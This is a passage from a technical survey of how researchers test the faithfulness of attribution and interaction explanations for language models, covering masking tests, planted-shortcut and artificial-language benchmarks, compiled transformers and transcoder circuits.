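The problem was therefore severe for the general model but hardly visible in the fine-tuned one, at least by this measure.

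The reason unfamiliar text makes a test misleading is less obvious. A common argument is that we can't tell whether the output changed because the model lost information or because the input confused it, but Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that replacing the tokens is clearly what changed the given trained model's prediction, and that a model used to such inputs would be a different model.

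Their own objection is that the result then depends partly on chance in training. Suppose a BERT model learns the sentiment of single words and never sees a mask during this training. Every masking explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for a lone mask token, and the sentiment data never determined that second output. Two training runs that started from different random weights could therefore learn the same sentiment for every word and still give different attributions. A large fall in the model's output after masking shows how the model behaves, but it may reveal little about what the model learned from ordinary text.

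Hase and colleagues therefore added a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens missing. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on reduced text. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the best comprehensiveness they could find also fell from 72.8 to 47.8 points, which does not mean that the explanations got worse. They explain that on unfamiliar inputs, it is easier to find tokens whose removal drives the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Another possible reason for the drop is that the reduced copies keep their original labels, which teaches the model to guess the answer from whatever remains.

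Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. They then use a statistical test to look for signs that inputs masked according to an explanation are still unfamiliar to the model. The test can expose clear failures, but it can't prove that the inputs are familiar. With RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, explanations that rely on masking became consistently more faithful after this training.

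Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh make the edits more natural without changing the model being tested. They train a second language model, the editor, to change the tested model's prediction by rewriting the words that an attribution method scores highest. The editor starts with 10% of the words and stops at 50%. A better attribution should require fewer changes. For the fine-tuned Gemma model on short film reviews, one editor had to rewrite 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient size. It had to rewrite 44.1% with SHAP scores, barely fewer than the 44.6% with random scores.

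Attribution methods ranked similarly across editors, but not when the researchers deleted or masked words instead. The choice of baseline also changed Jumelet and Zuidema's results on artificial languages. Rewriting can mislead too, because an editor might reverse a verdict by inserting a strong word in a place that originally had little effect. Rewriting therefore shows where a change could alter the output, not necessarily what produced the original output.

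### When the method and the test use the same masks

The choice of masks can also affect which explanation scores best. For example, if either passage A or passage B alone is enough to produce the model's output, the attribution scores with the lowest infidelity depend on which passages the test removes.

| Passages removed by the test | Best scores for A and B |
|---|---|
| one at a time | 0 and 0 |
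| each with probability 1/2 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| nearly always both, occasionally one | close to 1/2 and 1/2 |

The first row favours single deletions and the last favours Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the attribution with the lowest infidelity for a fixed set of perturbations is always a generalised least-squares fit to those perturbations. LIME also fits its scores by least squares, so a test that uses masks similar to LIME's gives it an advantage.

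Zhou and Shah prove that deleting one token at a time is the best possible attribution method on two faithfulness tests. One test checks whether deleting the top-scoring token changes the decision, and the other compares the attribution scores with the effects of deleting each token alone. The method does best because it measures the same deletion effects that the tests use.

Researchers searched directly for the token rankings that score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search builds each ranking one token at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency was 0.720 for the search, 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random scores. The researchers ask why anyone who treats these measures as the standard of quality would use LIME instead of the search.

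Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search exploits quirks of the measures. Its explanations also did well on average on other measures, and were competitive on tests with known answers. Optimising for a test is therefore not always harmful, but beating other methods on that test is not independent evidence of faithfulness. Even a crude search can do it. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens and kept whichever set scored best. With the same computing budget, this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

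Testing a method on new masks, as Kang and colleagues did for SPEX, prevents it from succeeding merely by fitting the masks it has seen. But success on new masks doesn't show that the explanation predicts the effects of other kinds of edits, such as the synonym substitutions in the trolley problem.

### Comparing two models

A larger fall in output after masking does not mean that one model's explanations are better than another's. Edin and colleagues compare their additive model with a second one, in which the four tokens contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1 for the full text, and their explanations are equally accurate because the scores are the tokens' exact contributions. But comprehensiveness is 0.9 for the second model, which relies mostly on one token, and 0.75 for the first.

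Interactions also change the range of possible scores. For the function

0.7 · (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ or x₄)

no ranking achieves a comprehensiveness above 0.6. If "and" replaces "or", the maximum is 0.925. Real models differ as well. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare such scores across models.

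They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order of the tokens, so a search estimates them for longer texts. On news articles, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness scores before and after rescaling was 0.90 for comparisons between attribution methods, but only 0.25 for comparisons between models. Raw scores are therefore much safer for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models.

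Masking can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a paper about the reasoning that models write before they answer, tests several measures on two models whose ranking the researchers had predicted. A measure based on masking attention clearly separated the models but reversed the predicted ranking.

In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) introduce FL-I²MoE, a network that classifies pairs of inputs, such as an image and a text. It has separate parts, called experts, for evidence from one input, evidence that works only in combination, and redundant evidence. Kim and colleagues zeroed the vectors of the top 5% to 30% of tokens and image patches in both this network and an ordinary transformer.

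Zeroing the highest-scoring tokens and patches hurt each model's performance more than zeroing random ones, which is reasonable evidence that the scores identify influential inputs. The drop was also larger in FL-I²MoE than in the ordinary transformer on all three datasets. Kim and colleagues interpret this as stronger faithfulness, but the two additive models show that a larger drop doesn't imply more faithful scores. FL-I²MoE may rely on fewer tokens, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or it may be more sensitive to zeroed vectors.

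They tested pairs within one model. From the top 10% of tokens and patches, they formed pairs with one member from each input, then masked either random pairs or those with the highest interaction scores. "Combination" refers to the Shapley interaction index, and "redundancy" refers to a score they devised.

| Task and measure | No masking | Combination: random pairs | Combination: top pairs | Redundancy: random pairs | Redundancy: top pairs |
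|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, F1 | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| App screen type, accuracy | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Hate speech, accuracy | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 |

The top pairs caused larger falls in five of the six comparisons, though Kim and colleagues report that they did so consistently. The exception was hate speech, where the combination score made no difference. Some of the other gaps are under one percentage point, and they come from a single trained model per dataset.

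They also argue that the gaps reflect interactions, because all the pairs come from the same pool of important tokens and patches. But tokens and patches in that pool can still differ in importance, and Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more important ones tend to have higher interaction scores. The top pairs may therefore cause larger falls just because their members are individually more important.

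The redundancy score can also be high when only one member of a pair matters, because it requires only that the larger of the two separate effects is strong and that revealing both members adds little to it. Two passages that each contain the answer get a score of 1, but so does one such passage paired with an irrelevant one. The ordinary interaction distinguishes these cases, since it is −1 in the first and 0 in the second. The test is also not independent of the method, because both the test and the interaction scores rely on zeroing.

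### Controlling how many words remain

Some tests try to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. An earlier method, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treats each score as a probability between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, it keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces the vector with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, it reverses the probabilities. The results are

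Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

where each D is the distance between the model's original output probabilities and those after the change, and D₀ is the distance when all the vectors are zero.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that a method can do well on Soft-NS just by giving every word a high score. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient-based method DeepLIFT kept 20. Random scores had the second-best Soft-NS of eight methods.

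Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. For a target of 0.7, α is 1/2, so the tokens are kept with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

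After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency result on both Llama and Mistral, another open-weight model. But several established methods still averaged below random scores on comprehensiveness. Most methods did better than random scores only for targets above 0.5. Huang and Chan are not sure whether the models need more context to do the tasks or whether the methods rank the top words badly.

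Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead of 0.919 to 0.887 depended on a single dataset, where it scored 2.40. (Scores can exceed 1 if changing the input has a larger effect than zeroing all of it.) Over the other four datasets, it averaged 0.55, just behind raw attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines based on its results on these same measures, while most competing methods kept their default settings. In an ordinary insertion test, Grad-ELLM did worse than every method except random scores and one other.

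The correction therefore makes the comparison fairer, but it does not remove the circularity or make the inputs familiar to the model. Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural text. They also ran a version with fixed attention, which leaves out the interactions that attention creates, and no method clearly led on comprehensiveness.

### Interventions that the model has trained on

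Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs account for unfamiliar inputs in their definition of faithfulness, introduced earlier. It combines agreement between predicted and observed changes with validity, meaning that the model's training covered inputs altered in the same way.

An explanation can easily agree with the model if the stated interventions are only single deletions. Scores of 0 for both passages A and B would pass if deleting either one alone didn't change the output. An explanation of interactions should therefore also have to predict the effect of removing tokens together.

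Madsen and colleagues apply the definition to Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to fill in masked tokens. Its training included many different masking rates, so masking a token gives it the kind of input it was trained on. They calculate its input attributions with Integrated Gradients, starting from the vector for the mask token, and say the model was trained on the states along the path. But masking in training replaces whole tokens, so training covers only the two ends of the path. A vector halfway between the mask and "never" does not correspond to any token. Their four interpretability metrics all concern concepts inside the model, and none checks whether the input scores predict the effect of masking. For input attribution, they therefore make a stronger case that masking is a valid test than that the scores agree with its results.

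The definition does not supply a better explanation for models without such training. Madsen and colleagues note that ordinary next-token models have no learned representation of a missing token. For these models, attributions based on masking fail the validity condition, however well they predict the results of masking. Additional training with masks can help, but the explanation then describes the newly trained model, not the original.

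For an existing model, we can instead make changes that leave ordinary text. If an answer may depend on two documents in a prompt, removing either or both still leaves a normal prompt. Comparing the outputs with both documents, each one alone, and neither shows whether the documents interact, with less risk that the result reflects strange input. But removing documents also shortens the text, and as the earlier averaging example showed, a change in length can create an interaction by itself. Replacing them with unrelated documents of similar length would avoid this but measure the interaction against a different baseline.

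## Do interaction methods recover the rules of models whose rules are known?

Instead of removing tokens from an ordinary model's input, some researchers create a model whose interactions they know in advance, and check whether an explanation method finds them. They can do this in several ways, and each gives a different degree of certainty:

- They can write a network's weights by hand, or have a program do it. They then know every step of the computation, but the network may be unlike any that training produces.
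- They can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a made-up word that always comes with a positive label. They can then confirm that the model relies on this word, but not how it processes the word or what it does with other texts.
- They can train a model to perfection on an artificial task with a known rule. They then know that its answers agree with the rule on strings like those in the test, but it is a further inference that the model follows the rule. The small arithmetic transformer of Baniecki and colleagues comes close to this case.

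### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to film reviews and online comments and made them determine the label. In one version, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token also appears. In another, the order of "#0" and "#1" determines it. The two tokens can be up to 50 tokens apart, so both versions contain a non-local interaction.

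Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. BERT and LSTM models trained on the altered data labelled over 99.9% of new shortcut texts correctly on average, while models trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, the rate expected by chance.

The researchers then measured what share of a method's top-ranked tokens belonged to the shortcut. For BERT, ranking tokens by the size of the gradient scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on every dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, it scored only about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, so it typically found just one of the two tokens. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored perfectly for the LSTM when a single token decided the label, but as low as 0.35 when two tokens did. Success on single-token shortcuts therefore does not reliably predict success on interactions. A perfect score on a two-token shortcut shows that a method found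 both tokens, but not that it detected their joint effect. Bastings and colleagues did not test interaction methods but suggest doing so in later work.

Knowing which shortcut a model uses also doesn't reveal how the model implements it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and traced their effect in GPT-2 to the first MLP layer and a few late attention heads. They copied only this circuit's activations from reviews with the "bad" actor's name into the same reviews with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on accuracy for positive reviews and 69% for negative ones, so the rest of the effect must have come through other parts of the model.

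### Two artificial languages

The main test of interaction methods comes from Jumelet and Zuidema, who trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones. Each network had a single layer with a hidden state of 20 numbers and reached 100% accuracy on training and test strings. They report figures only for LSTMs, but say that transformers gave similar results.

In the identity-rule language, the first two symbols of a string are the same and the rest are random, so only the first two should interact. The alphabet has three symbols, and strings are at most 20 symbols long. Changing one of the first two symbols, as in "aabcb" to "cabcb", corrupts the string.

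The other language, Dyck-2, consists of strings of correctly nested round and square brackets. It is a simple model of non-local dependency because each closing bracket must match an opening bracket that may be far away. The strings have up to 20 brackets, so as many as 18 can separate a matching pair. The researchers corrupted a string by changing one bracket to any other bracket.

Suppose a network outputs 1 for strings that are well-formed under the bracket grammar and 0 for all others. We can measure interactions in "([])" with a baseline that replaces each removed bracket with the other type facing the same way, so "(" becomes "[". The table compares the outer brackets, which match each other, with the two opening brackets, which don't.

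| Brackets replaced | Outer pair | Output | Opening brackets | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | ([]) | 1 | ([]) | 1 |
| first only | [[]) | 0 | [[]) | 0 |
| second only | ([]] | 0 | ((]) | 0 |
| both |  | 1 | [(]) | 0 |
| Interaction | | 2 | | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index averages over the other contexts too and gives 4/3 for each matched pair and 1/3 for every other pair. Each bracket therefore interacts most strongly with its partner, as it should.

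Jumelet and Zuidema score methods by the Average Relative Rank (ARR):

ARR = (1/|I|) Σ R(i, j) / (N − 1), summed over the pairs (i, j) in I

Here, I is the set of pairs that depend on each other in the grammar, and N is the length of the string. R(i, j) is the rank of j among the interactions of i, from 0 for the weakest to N − 1 for the strongest. If N is 4 and one bracket's partner ranks highest while another's ranks second highest, their relative ranks are 3/3 and 2/3, which average 5/6. Random scores give an average of about 0.5.

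ARR doesn't measure the size of the interactions, and it covers only tokens that have a partner. In the identity-rule language, a method could report strong false interactions among the later symbols and still score 1.

### Which methods found the rules

The table gives the ARR for the identity rule. Group Ablation measures how much the output falls when both tokens are removed, so it includes their separate effects. The last two rows use baselines drawn from well-formed or corrupted strings.

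| Baseline | Group Ablation | Archipelago | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Well-formed | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93. Every method in the table recovered the rule with at least one baseline, but only the two Shapley indices did so with both kinds of sampled string.

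Dyck-2 is harder, and Jumelet and Zuidema tried more baselines on it. "Swap" is the replacement used in the example above. "Frequency" draws each missing bracket at random according to how common it is, and "position" also considers the bracket's position in the string. "Joint" draws all the missing brackets together but ignores the visible ones. "Fitted" is the observational baseline, which takes the visible brackets into account.

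| Baseline | Group Ablation | Archipelago | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Swap | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |
| Well-formed | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 |
| Corrupted | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| Frequency | 0.822 | | 0.876 | 0.881 | |
| Position | 0.821 | | 0.885 | 0.906 | |
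| Joint | 0.938 | | 0.923 | 0.952 | |
| Fitted | 0.956 | | 0.989 | 0.991 | |

The plain Hessian fell to 0.413, below chance. The baseline mattered at least as much as the method. With the zero vector as the baseline, the Shapley indices did little better than chance, perhaps because a zero vector does not represent a bracket and the network never learned how to respond to it.

The swap baseline worked almost perfectly, but only someone who already knew the grammar would have a reason to choose it, because it relies on the fact that swapping both members of a matched pair leaves the string well-formed. The fitted baseline did almost as well and needs only the data. However, Jumelet and Zuidema could compute it because they could generate every string up to a certain length, which is impossible for English.

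Group Ablation's perfect score is possible only if the order given by the printed formula is reversed. Swapping a matched pair doesn't change the output, so the formula gives matched pairs the lowest value, when they need to rank highest.

Archipelago and Integrated Hessians both reached 1.00 on the identity rule with one baseline, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that they consistently fail is too strong. Archipelago may do badly on brackets because it merges pairs that share a token. In the example above, even unmatched brackets interact to some extent, so merging could put the whole string into one group.

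On a third language, made of palindromes, Group Ablation and the two Shapley indices again scored 0.999 or 1.000 with the right baselines. But this time Group Ablation scored higher with the joint baseline than with the fitted one, so the best baseline for one task may not be the best for another.

### Must a perfect model use the grammar's rule?

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by relying on the grammar's rules. This is convincing for the identity rule, at least as a claim about behaviour, because only the first two symbols distinguish the two classes. But the network might memorise the three allowed pairs, "aa", "bb" and "cc", instead of comparing the symbols.

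For Dyck-2, the argument has a gap because a network could classify every string in the data correctly by only counting brackets, without checking how they nest. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and changing any single bracket upsets at least one of these balances. A network that only counted would wrongly accept "([)]", but such strings never occur among the corrupted examples.

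The near-perfect ranks suggest that the LSTM did more than count. A counting network would output 1 for "[(])" in the example above, so the interaction between the two opening brackets would rise from 1 to 2, the same as for the matched pair. The Shapley interaction index would also give the two pairs equal scores, so a method could not consistently rank the right partner first. But this reasoning is circular, because the model was supposed to be a check on the explanations. Running the network on strings like "([)]" would be a more direct test.

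In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) note that random strings often look so unlike valid ones that a network can reject them without learning the underlying algorithm. The team therefore made half of their negative examples by editing valid strings, usually in only a few places. Even then, a single edit can leave a cue such as an unequal count.

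They also found that LSTMs often did better than transformers on 18 languages, especially on longer test strings, which makes the missing transformer figures more important. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that the architecture matters little because their methods treat the network as a black box. This holds when two networks give the same output for every string the method tries. But networks that agree on all real strings can still have different derivatives and respond differently to a zero vector.

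A transformer's outputs can also follow the grammar without any attention head visibly matching brackets. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next bracket in strings with limited nesting. The textbook solution keeps a stack, a list of open brackets with the latest on top, and a head could imitate it by attending to the last unclosed bracket. Most of their models didn't attend this way, even with an accuracy of at least 97%.

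Wen and colleagues explain why with a theorem about two-layer transformers whose first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket. Adding a matched pair such as "()" to the earlier text shouldn't change which brackets may come next, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel. Under mild conditions, this requires that

score(q, opening bracket) − score(q, its partner)

is the same for every closing bracket q that attends to the pair. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives equal weight to every position. An interaction index based on outputs could still correctly link the two brackets, but a researcher who inspected the attention pattern would see no sign of the link.

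### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. Nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses for this task. As a substitute, they used the grammatical links found by an automatic parser, which connect each word to a "parent", such as "sugar" to "mixed" in "I mixed the sugar into the butter". They limited the sentences to 14 tokens so they could compute the Shapley indices exactly.

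| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Frequency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | | |

The best ARR was 0.757, against about 0.5 for random scores. In a 14-token sentence, an ARR of 0.757 means that about three other tokens ranked above the parent on average. The order of the baselines also differed from that for the Shapley indices on Dyck-2. The zero vector was the worst baseline there but the best here, and the joint baseline was no longer better than the frequency baseline but worse.

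A method that is faithful on a small, controlled model may not be faithful on a large language model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem. They offer two interpretations of their results. Either success on artificial languages doesn't predict success on RoBERTa, or it does, and RoBERTa uses grammatical links less than they expected. Their experiment can't distinguish between these because it has no independent record of RoBERTa's interactions.

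Random scores are also a weak comparison because parents are often close to their dependants, so a method that merely favoured nearby words would beat 0.5 without detecting any grammar. Some real alignment is still plausible, since Singhvi and colleagues found a link between grammar and interaction strength in BERT at equal distances. In the CoLA test, agreement with the parser fell as sentences got longer, with a rank correlation of −0.38 for Group Ablation with the padding token. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to the larger number of competing words, but ARR already adjusts for length, so the alignment itself may be weaker in longer sentences.

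One way to narrow the gap is to make the artificial language more natural. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes models trained on text generated by a grammar derived from English sentences. Because the grammar is known, the best achievable perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is also known. It was 183.1, and a small GPT-2 model reached 192.8. Since the model was not perfect, the argument from perfect accuracy no longer applies. The experiments did not test interaction methods, and Jumelet calls extending controlled tests to realistic text an open problem.

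### Transformers with known circuits

*Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs into transformer weights, so researchers have a complete description of the mechanism and don't have to work out what training produced. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two main kinds of variable correspond to sequences and attention patterns (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled models may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

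*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the models more realistic. It trains a new transformer to respond to swapped activations the same way as the compiled one, and penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit. The benchmark has 85 such models, plus one based on the circuit that supplies the recipient's name in sentences about Alice and Bob. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a successor that annotates the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits and tests whether AI agents can describe them.

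These benchmarks score circuits or descriptions of components, not interactions between tokens, but they show that a faithfulness test can reject the better explanation even when it is available. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size in ten InterpBench models. The usual faithfulness test replaces all signals outside a circuit and measures how closely the output matches the original. The paper checked whether the circuits that scored higher on this test also gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts.

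The test ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the model, when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 8.4% to 70.2% when they were zeros. As on Dyck-2, zeros were a poor baseline for most models. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors, so replacing signals outside the circuit at least partly caused the errors. However, the check on new prompts also replaces those signals, so it isn't fully independent of the test.

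Knowing a task's rules doesn't settle which circuit researchers will report either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on short logical proofs generated by fixed rules. Many attention heads had equal scores, so the overlap between the important heads of an ordinary model and those of a model with mostly zero weights depended on how the researchers broke ties. The overlap seemed large at first, but it fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

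### Tests that plant interactions directly

A few newer benchmarks include known interactions, though not between the tokens of a text. *XAI-Units* (2025) contains hand-built networks in which one input changes the weight of another. Suppose the output is x when c = 0 and 3x when c = 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Setting x to zero lowers it by 6, and setting c to zero lowers it by 4. The benchmark uses 6 and 4 as the correct attributions. SHAP would give 4 and 2, which is correct by SHAP's own definition, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

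*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) plants interactions in language models' answers to survey questions. It starts with data that contain only separate effects of attributes such as gender identity and orientation, then shifts the answers for chosen combinations by a known amount. Researchers can then count both the interactions a method misses and those it wrongly reports, which ARR does not do. But the data describe patterns across many answers, not how a model combines distant words in one prompt.

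*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes the rule behind the data from what a model has learned. On models fitted to tabular data with known interactions, 91% to 95% of the pairs that dedicated interaction indices ranked highest were correct, compared with 86% to 91% for Oh's method. Oh's method recovered the interactions exactly when applied to the true functions, so some of its errors on fitted models may reflect imperfect learning by the models.

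A method can also find the right pair without finding the rule. Oh points out that "or" and "and" can produce the same interaction score. For "A or B", with both inputs on and a baseline with both off, the interaction is −1, as it was for the two passages that contain the same answer. For "A and B", the interaction is also −1 if the input has only A on and the baseline has only B on. Keeping A from the input and B from the baseline turns both on, which gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model needs both inputs or just one.

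## Can an explanation predict a model's behaviour and still misdescribe its mechanism?

An attribution graph describes a model through a transcoder, whose training doesn't require it to compute the MLP outputs the same way the model does. In the month arithmetic example, a person came up with the twelve-month clock, which gave the right answers by the wrong steps. A transcoder can learn this kind of explanation during training without anyone noticing.

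Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, attributes this risk to researchers' shift from describing a layer's activations to describing its computation. A sparse autoencoder's description of the activations is unlikely to mislead if it is accurate and readable. A transcoder describes how the layer turns its input into its output, but it can produce the same output through a different calculation from the layer's.

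### A memorised input

Olah's toy example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For x₁ = −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. The training inputs were lists in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder learned features that matched the layer's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one fixed list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training inputs. The layer stayed the same and gave p no special treatment, but the transcoder developed a feature that recognised p and wrote it to the output:

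p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. For the input p, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature writes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. This one feature replaces three ordinary features, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that such features form only when the data contain a repeated input and training penalises active features.

The error appears when the input changes slightly. If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer raises only y₂. The memorised feature raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 0.1 each, so a graph would wrongly show x₂ influencing y₁ and y₃.

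The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes, from each input to each output. Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where each neuron may serve several concepts and so blur the slopes.

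Olah also argues that a transcoder that replaces only one layer at a time can't stray far from the model, because it has to match the model's state after each layer. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this restriction, since a feature that reads an early layer can write directly to the output of a much later one.

### A network with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines what can go wrong. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

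(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is therefore 1 only if both pairs differ.

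| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, it used eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of the features each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and set e, f, g, h and i together. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding values to zero.

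A graph based on this transcoder would show i coming straight from a, b, c and d. The researchers also trained a per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer. It learned a second-layer feature that reads e, f, g and h, as the real network does.

Testing the 16 inputs can't distinguish the two accounts, but intervening inside the network can. If we set e to 0 in the first row of the table, the network's output becomes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. In the cross-layer account, i doesn't depend on e, so it should stay at 1.

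### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

When the expression is true, a step-by-step account needs at least one active feature in each layer, while the shortcut needs only one in total. Once a feature is active, writing to further layers adds little to the penalty, or nothing if the penalty only counts active features.

Some penalties also depend on the size of what a feature writes, but they join its vectors for all layers into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers then has a combined length of √N, whereas N separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of N. For 16 layers, the lengths are 4 and 16.

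The shortcut has a drawback, because a lookup table can require many features. A similar network that joins ten XORs with AND would need 21 neurons, but the lookup table would need 1,024 features, one for each of the 2¹⁰ inputs that make the expression true. The penalty applies to features that are active at the same time, not to the size of the dictionary, but a transcoder has a limited number of features. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be impractical for larger problems, in which case the transcoder would have to represent intermediate steps.

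They suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would be N, but they had not tested this. A reader who tried a similar change on transcoders for the Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. This informal result is a reason to doubt that the change would be enough by itself.

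### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so there is only indirect evidence that explanations in practice can predict a model's behaviour and still misdescribe its mechanism. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matching conditions. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout.

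They then compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt they took the positive edges leading to the most probable next token and calculated

share(n) = edges from layers 0 to n / edges from all layers

This share grew steadily with n when a per-layer transcoder was used, but with a cross-layer transcoder the first two layers supplied nearly everything. The paper's text gives the number of prompts as 60, split equally among memorised passages, prompts written by hand and random sentences from the internet, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 45.

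Both findings fit the theory, but the design of cross-layer transcoders could also explain them. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to represent a feature only once, at the start, when that feature persists through many layers. Early layers would therefore have more features and stronger edges even if every graph were correct. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so they may differ in more than their design.

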